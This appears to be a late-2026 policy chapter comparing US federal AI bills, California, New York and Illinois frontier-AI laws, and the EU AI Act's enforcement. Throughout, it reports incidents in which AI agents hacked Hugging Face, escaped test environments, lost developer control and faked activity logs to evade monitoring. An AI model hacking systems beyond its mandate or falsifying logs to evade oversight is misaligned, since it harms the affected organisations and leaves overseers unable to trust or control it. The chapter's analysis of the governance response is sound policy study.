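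The Supreme Court described such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. Parts of the July FRONTIER Act seem written with such a challenge in mind. The department bears the burden of proof at the hearing, and a court must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might have to keep a model offline for 45 days first. The MONITOR Act would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it would require approval for every advanced model, including harmless ones.

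### Voters, money and lobbying

Polls suggest that most Americans want more regulation. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, but a newer poll in the publication Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

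These majorities have put less pressure on Congress than one might expect. The Pew question was about AI in general, so a respondent might have been thinking of deepfakes or job applications. People can also want a law without choosing a candidate because of it. Background checks for gun buyers were very popular after Sandy Hook, but the bill to expand them still failed.

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January. The result is poor evidence that voters demanded AI regulation, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy. Democratic control could still matter a great deal for AI, since the majority chooses the committee chairs and decides what gets a vote.

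Both sides of the AI debate spent money on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Money from the two sides of the gun debate often cancels out after school shootings, but Leading the Future's opening commitments were more than five times Anthropic's contribution. Transformer predicts that spending on AI in the 2028 election will far exceed spending in the midterms.

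Large donations can influence politicians who don't receive them. A member of Congress who sees donors fund a campaign against a colleague may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, particularly if few voters would reward it. This effect is very hard to measure because it consists mostly of bills that members choose not to write.

The companies also lobby on the details. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with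 the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them. The bill would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also fears that passing it would end the chance of getting a better law. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same numerical thresholds, but it is stronger in that it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and requires verifiers to have a license. His objection about stopping dangerous models applies to some extent to both bills, since the FRONTIER Act would also close off other routes to doing so. I still agree that a weak law could be worse than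 a short delay, because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it.

### Why the bills got stronger

In June, the leading proposals overrode state laws and relied on private audits. By December, they left stronger state laws in place and called for government approval or testing. Hashim and colleagues call the change on state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

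The improvements made by July came too early for the election to explain them, and they preceded most of the disclosures about AI agents. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override and the stronger audits in a statement on Capitol Releases, and credited the sponsors with listening to feedback. Bullock traces the wider change in the debate to Mythos. So a capability milestone probably helped get the bill written, and its critics made it stricter.

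There is good evidence that incidents influenced the later bills. On September 13, seven weeks before the election, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Three days later, the ARI letter asked for government standards, tests before internal use, and strong state laws to be preserved. The SAFE AI Act does all of this. Its liability rule also describes almost exactly what happened when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. The announcement of the Act's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quoted Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments" and Beyer on recent incidents and expert warnings.

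Politicians would be unlikely to say they toughened a bill because their party won an election, so their statements don't rule that out. The election is the better explanation for Trahan's revision. While Republicans controlled the House, she needed Obernolte and some concession on state laws to have any chance of a vote. After November, she could drop the override and publish the bill without him. The election explains the SAFE AI Act less well, because its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praised the room it leaves for states.

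My best guess is that the incidents supplied much of the bill's content and the election made it seem worth proposing. It was also easy to propose, because the sponsors of a bill introduced in December, a month before it expires, don't yet have to bargain for votes. Such a bill mostly shows what they want from the next Congress.

That bargaining will still be difficult in January. A Democratic House could pass any of these bills, but the Senate would need Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump will still be president. The most likely way around this is probably to attach a few provisions to a bill that has to pass, as Congress did when it put the Pentagon's AGI committee into a defense bill.

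Investigations are easier than legislation because a committee can hold a hearing without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang about whether a customer had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. The Senate Banking Committee is due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in the new House. It could ask why the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June and demand to see the testing framework that the White House has kept secret since August.

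## State laws on frontier AI and the attempt to override them

The main binding rules on American frontier developers come from the states. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 they had not overridden any of these three.

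### The bill California rejected

The first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It required developers of the most expensive models to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year, and maintain a kill switch. During the debate, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

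Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a reasonable criticism of any compute threshold, but it can't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

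After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the recommendations in their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), Wiener made further concessions to the bill's opponents. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold above which developers face the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed the state attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and has said that the law "does a little, not enough".

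### What the three laws require

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
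- report critical safety incidents to the same office

The law uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as the July FRONTIER Act, but it doesn't say how low the risk has to be. Each company sets its own standard, and a company with a vague framework will be hard to catch breaking it.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version has lower fines than the original proposal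 and no third-party audits. However, it has its own regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules.

Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which otherwise closely follows the other two state laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
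| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final text signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits a year later |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
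| Who enforces it | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | Attorney general |

### One incident under three laws

Suppose that in March 2028, when every rule in the table applies, a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is using a new frontier model internally. The model gets out of the company's network and disables a hospital's computers, and two patients die. The company discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6. This counts as a critical safety incident in California, because the company lost control of a frontier model and people died. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions.

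1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, if the model still puts lives at risk, the company must have alerted the police or another suitable authority under California law. Illinois also requires a call to law enforcement in this situation.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, the company must have reported the incident to New York's new office. It must also have told the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general, who both receive reports under the bill as Particle News describes it.
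3. By March 21, California's Office of Emergency Services must have its report, including whether the incident involved internal use.
4. At the next annual audit, the auditor that Illinois requires checks whether the company complied with the law.
5. In early 2029, California publishes an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

California exempts the incident report from its public records law, so the public might learn nothing official until that summary is released, and the summary does not have to identify the company.

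Under SB 53, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company reported late, misled the public about its precautions or broke its own framework, but not for the deaths themselves. For a company this size, $1 million is a little over four hours of revenue. The law also gives the state no power to take the model offline. The patients' families could still sue under ordinary law.

If the hospital had recovered before anyone was hurt, the company would probably not have had to report anything in California. Something similar happened in July 2026.

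### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions while attacking Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

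That decision is open to argument, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than the exclusion for safety evaluations that KQED describes, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The attorney general could therefore argue that the attack was reportable, though he would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

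Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress partly on his AI record, so he had reason to say so, but the bill's mandatory audits might well have drawn attention to weak monitoring earlier. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years.

Little else is known about how companies have complied. The largest developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state would have no systematic way to check whether companies followed them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The number of incidents companies have reported isn't public. California's first annual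 summary is due in January 2027.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Such ambiguity helps a company because the law holds it to its own promises.

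The biggest enforcement action so far relies mainly on older law. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the summer's attacks. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The older laws may have been more attractive because they let a court order a company to change its behavior. The Iowa Attorney General has led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, also citing existing consumer protection and privacy laws.

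Bonta's complaint says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents. These are one side's allegations, but if the figure is right, there were far more incidents than the public knew about.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules, a sensible aim when the technology changes so fast. But in the most important case of the law's first year, the public evidence came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators. OpenAI gave the investigators access on the condition that they would not examine how well its safeguards had worked.

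OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's revenue threshold should limit that danger unless California lowers it.

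### The attempt to override the states

Congress refused twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of the president's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill, as Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) recounts.

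President Trump turned to an executive order on December 11, 2025, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. The order also sought federal legislation, because a president can't repeal a state law. As ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes, the laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

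The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, but the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) reported in a May newsletter that the department still hadn't published it. Another law firm, Baker Botts, had named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible targets.

The Justice Department instead challenged Colorado's law, the only one the order named. That law requires developers and users of AI to take care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, and does not address catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, and the department asked to join the case 15 days later. According to the law firm Proskauer, this appears to be the first time the federal government tried to strike down a state AI law under the order. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Colorado was already preparing to revise the law, so even if the state backed down, that would be weak evidence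 of the administration's power.

The department's argument that the Colorado law itself forces companies to discriminate would not work against SB 53. In another case, which may matter more for frontier laws, xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. SB 53 also makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a judge refused to suspend the training data law and that xAI has appealed.

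The order may still have discouraged some states. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggested that it might already have affected New York, because Hochul moved to revise the RAISE Act on the day Trump signed the order. Her stated objections and California's example explain the revision at least as well. Illinois passed a stricter law less than six months after the order.

Congress remains the more serious threat to these laws, although its main proposals of December would leave them in place.

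### One national rule or several state ones

The usual argument against state laws is that they create a patchwork of conflicting rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, already see a patchwork emerging. A company that operates nationally has to follow several state laws, and each new one requires more lawyers and paperwork.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weak for frontier AI so far. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it. A company above the revenue threshold can satisfy all three laws by writing one framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. California can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is created. The patchwork is a bigger problem for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which affect many more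 businesses and differ more from state to state. It could become a problem for frontier AI too if New York's new office writes very different rules.

Other arguments for a national rule are stronger. A state has no access to classified intelligence and can't do much about foreign developers. Its oversight depends on agencies set up for other purposes, such as California's emergency office. There is also a democratic objection to state laws. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so companies will probably apply those states' rules everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks Congress is the right place to regulate AI.

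The best argument against overriding the state laws is that Congress hasn't passed a federal law to take their place. Replacing them with an equally strong federal law would be an improvement, but the moratorium would have replaced them with nothing. Experience with state rules may also help Congress write a better law. For example, the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in how California defines an incident, and federal drafters can now avoid that gap.

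### Milestones or ordinary state politics?

Advances in AI helped make the case for these laws. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener cited "capability jumps" that the companies had reported, and SB 53 refers to advances in what models can do. But ordinary politics explains more of the timing. SB 53 followed a veto, an expert report and a year of bargaining. The RAISE Act became weaker between June 2025 and March 2026, even though AI systems improved over that period.

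Illinois's SB 315 is the state law most likely to have been influenced by a milestone. The legislature passed it in May 2026, about seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The votes were 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to AnIntent. Mythos may have made it easier to vote for the bill, but the text came mostly from California and New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

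The Hugging Face attack had a more visible effect on what state officials did, leading to a hearing, investigations and Bonta's lawsuit. In early September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the attack a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. But the attack can't have prompted the three laws, because Governor JB Pritzker signed the last of them on July 6, three days before it began.

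## The European Union's AI Act and its rules for the largest models

The European Union (EU) has much stronger legal powers over frontier AI developers than California, which can fine a developer $1 million but can't take its model offline. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to fine a developer 3% of its worldwide revenue and demand that it withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. As of early December, its only publicly known use of these powers was to ask companies for information.

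The Act is also probably the clearest case of an advance in AI changing a binding law, because ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still writing it.

### How the Act works

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI and not the models themselves. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases.
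- **High:** Some uses are legal but come with strict duties, such as managing risks and keeping records. Examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.
- **Limited:** Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and label deepfakes.
- **Minimal:** Everything else, such as a spam filter, has no new duties.

A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use. The Act therefore gives the developers of such models separate duties that don't depend on how anyone uses the models. If a software company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the software company for the tool.

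Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers have further duties if their model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines systemic risks as those that come from the most powerful models' abilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents as examples.

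### What the developer of a systemic-risk model must do

The extra duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The developer must:

1. **Notify the Commission** within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. A company usually knows this before training ends, so the Commission may hear about a model months before the public does.
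2. **Evaluate the model**, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.
3. **Assess and reduce systemic risks** from the model's development, release and use.
4. **Report serious incidents** "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and describe possible remedies.
5. **Secure the model** and the computers that hold it, mainly so that nobody can steal the weights.

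The AI Act is stricter than California's SB 53 because the European Commission can decide that a company's precautions are inadequate, while SB 53 lets each company set its own standard. But the Act doesn't create a licensing system, since a developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

### The Code of Practice

The five duties are vague. For instance, the Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how long "undue delay" is. Independent experts appointed by the Commission filled in much of the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025 after consultations with about 1,000 participants. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

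A company that signs the safety chapter has to define levels of risk in advance, decide which it will accept, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally also has to use independent outside evaluators, which California and New York don't require.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

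| What happened | Deadline after the company learns of it |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the hospital in the imagined accident of March 2028 had been in Europe, the company would probably have had two days to report it, one day less than in New York. But Europe allows much more time than New York for reporting a death alone.

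Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the five duties, and under Article 55 it must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. Signing mostly makes it easier to show compliance, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

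### How the rules for models got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It would have regulated AI products according to their intended use, much as the EU regulates toys and lifts.

Lawmakers began working on the missing rules before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, a year before the release, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a draft article on general-purpose AI that mostly exempted its developers. In 2022 the French government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed giving those developers some of the duties for high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of this proposal on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced a text that had taken months to negotiate.

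The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it was free to react. In June 2023 it voted to require developers of "foundation models", large models that others can build on, to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Unlike the Council's approach, these duties applied to the model itself and not only to its possible high-risk uses. The separate category for the most powerful models came later, in the final negotiations between the Parliament and the Council, after OpenAI had released GPT-4.

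Those negotiations nearly failed over this issue. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. They argued that the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. France wanted to protect Mistral, which was seven months old, and Germany had a similar company in Aleph Alpha. Members of the Parliament walked out of one meeting over the three governments' opposition.

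The two sides reached a compromise on December 8, after about three days of talks. The Parliament kept binding duties for the most powerful models. The three governments got a threshold high enough to exclude nearly every model that existed at the time, lighter rules for many open-source models, and a major role for a code of practice.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably led the EU to add the separate duties on models and the systemic-risk category, neither of which was in the Council's text of December 2022. The Act itself, and the idea that general-purpose AI needed some kind of rule, had other causes. The same advances also created opposition to the rules, because the investors who rushed to fund Mistral in 2023 gave France a company to protect.

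The timing of ChatGPT's release mattered a great deal, because the Act was already halfway through the legislative process and negotiators had to agree on a text before the European elections of June 2024. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the EU would probably have had a finished law with weak rules for models, and would have needed a new proposal to strengthen them. Even with this head start, the Commission could not enforce the rules for models until more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

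### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require a developer to hand over documents and information. It can also evaluate a model, with or without outside experts, and request access to the source code. Under Article 93 in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can then ask the developer to follow the rules, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

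The Commission can fine a company that refuses any of these measures, even though it only "requests" them. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in revenue could be fined up to €60 million. For companies with less than €500 million in revenue, including startups with no sales, the maximum is €15 million.

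The procedure also protects companies. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It has no equivalent of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which worked within hours. That makes abuse less likely but could delay action against a model that is already doing harm.

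The AI Office is also small. Its unit for evaluating models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the easiest way to learn what happens inside a company.

### The first four months of enforcement

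The Commission got its powers just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company blog post. Euractiv, which covered the Commission's first requests in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published. According to a California official, OpenAI did not have to report the incident in that state, where it is based.

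On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The Commission didn't name the recipients at the time. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. He describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative".

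The Commission's language got tougher after more incidents came to light. On September 11 a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks their models had carried out, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had looked at documents the two companies had volunteered and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it went back to both with more questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what it wanted to know:

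- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, fine or withdrawal under these powers. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, and the Commission has to gather facts first. But a group of civil society organizations, researchers and members of the Parliament wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, withdrawals and fines would follow if needed. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The EU has little capacity to check a company's claims about its compute or test results.

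The Act may not cover lab incidents in which a model escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it does, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute what the Act covers. The Act regulates models that companies have put on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market.

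This exclusion would be hard to rely on if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe, but it is less clear whether it covers an unreleased model. The Commission could argue that the Act requires developers to reduce risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. It could also cite its own *General FAQ*, which explains that using a model internally can count as putting it on the market if the work is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer would reply that a hacking test does neither, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

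### American models that Europeans couldn't use

When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, the Act's duties were in force but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The Act would have been of limited use anyway, because it lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but doesn't let it make an American company give European banks and power companies early access so they can fix their software. A company can also legally avoid most of the duties by withholding its model from Europe entirely.

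The US export order against Anthropic in June made this dependence obvious, because it also cut off European customers and the Act gave the EU no means of restoring their access. A hacker with a similar model could still attack a European network, whether or not anyone in Europe could buy the model.

The Commission was publicly cautious about the restricted models. In September it declined to discuss which versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports. Its August announcement did mention risks to European cybersecurity among those that had "recently drawn public attention", and by November the AI Office was briefing an advisory forum on a separate action plan for cybersecurity and AI. The open letter to EU leaders describes Mythos as having led a "seismic shift" in risk. Mythos therefore seems to have made the EU more concerned without changing its rules for models, which already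 covered cyberattacks.

### The Digital Omnibus

While AI systems were getting better at hacking, the EU was loosening other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, on November 19, 2025. The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council on June 29. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have started to apply.

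| Rule | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Hidden labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

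The Omnibus also weakened a few duties permanently. Companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The Omnibus also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into separate safety rules.

The official reasons are mostly practical. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite delays in writing the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and in setting up national authorities. This is believable because, according to a Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had reported their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Enforcing the high-risk rules without standards or regulators would have been unfair to careful companies and too lenient on careless ones. Late standards are a good reason to delay the rules, but they don't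 justify permanent exemptions.

The regulation left the dates for the general-purpose model rules unchanged and gave the AI Office authority over AI products that a company builds on its own models. It also directs the Commission to give the office enough skilled permanent staff. But it removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code of Practice, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The reason given in the recitals is that codes have "limited legal effect".

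### Why the EU loosened rules as AI improved

The Omnibus is best explained as part of a wider effort to simplify EU laws that looked expensive, rather than as a judgment about AI. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind economically, and that November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the ten packages that followed, which also simplify rules on farming, chemicals, cars and sustainability.

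In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs over European digital rules. It is unclear how much either influenced the Omnibus, which gave businesses most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for the largest models.

The Commission proposed the delays almost five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos can't have prompted the proposal. Nor can the attack on Hugging Face have affected the votes in the Parliament and Council, which were finished before it happened. However, the Parliament and Council reached their deal in early May, a month after Mythos, and still went ahead with the delays. The new danger was in hacking, while the delayed rules covered things like unfair hiring software, so this is less contradictory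 than it sounds. A more capable model doesn't obviously make it more urgent to regulate how banks score borrowers, though more banks will probably use AI to do it.

The one ban that the Omnibus added came out of a scandal over Grok, the AI tool of the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexualized images made with Grok appeared there. The investigation used an older law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The original proposal for the Omnibus predated the scandal and contained no such ban. Lawmakers added it in spring 2026, and it took effect on December 2.

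The ban followed visible harm to real people, not a new capability. Software that could undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019. Almost no politician wanted to defend the harm, and a bill amending the relevant law was already moving through the Parliament.

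## China, Britain, other countries and international agreements

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. No other major government responded to an AI milestone with binding national rules so quickly. But those rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public. Chinese officials have since become more worried about losing control of AI, but they have not yet made laws to address that risk.

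### China's binding rules

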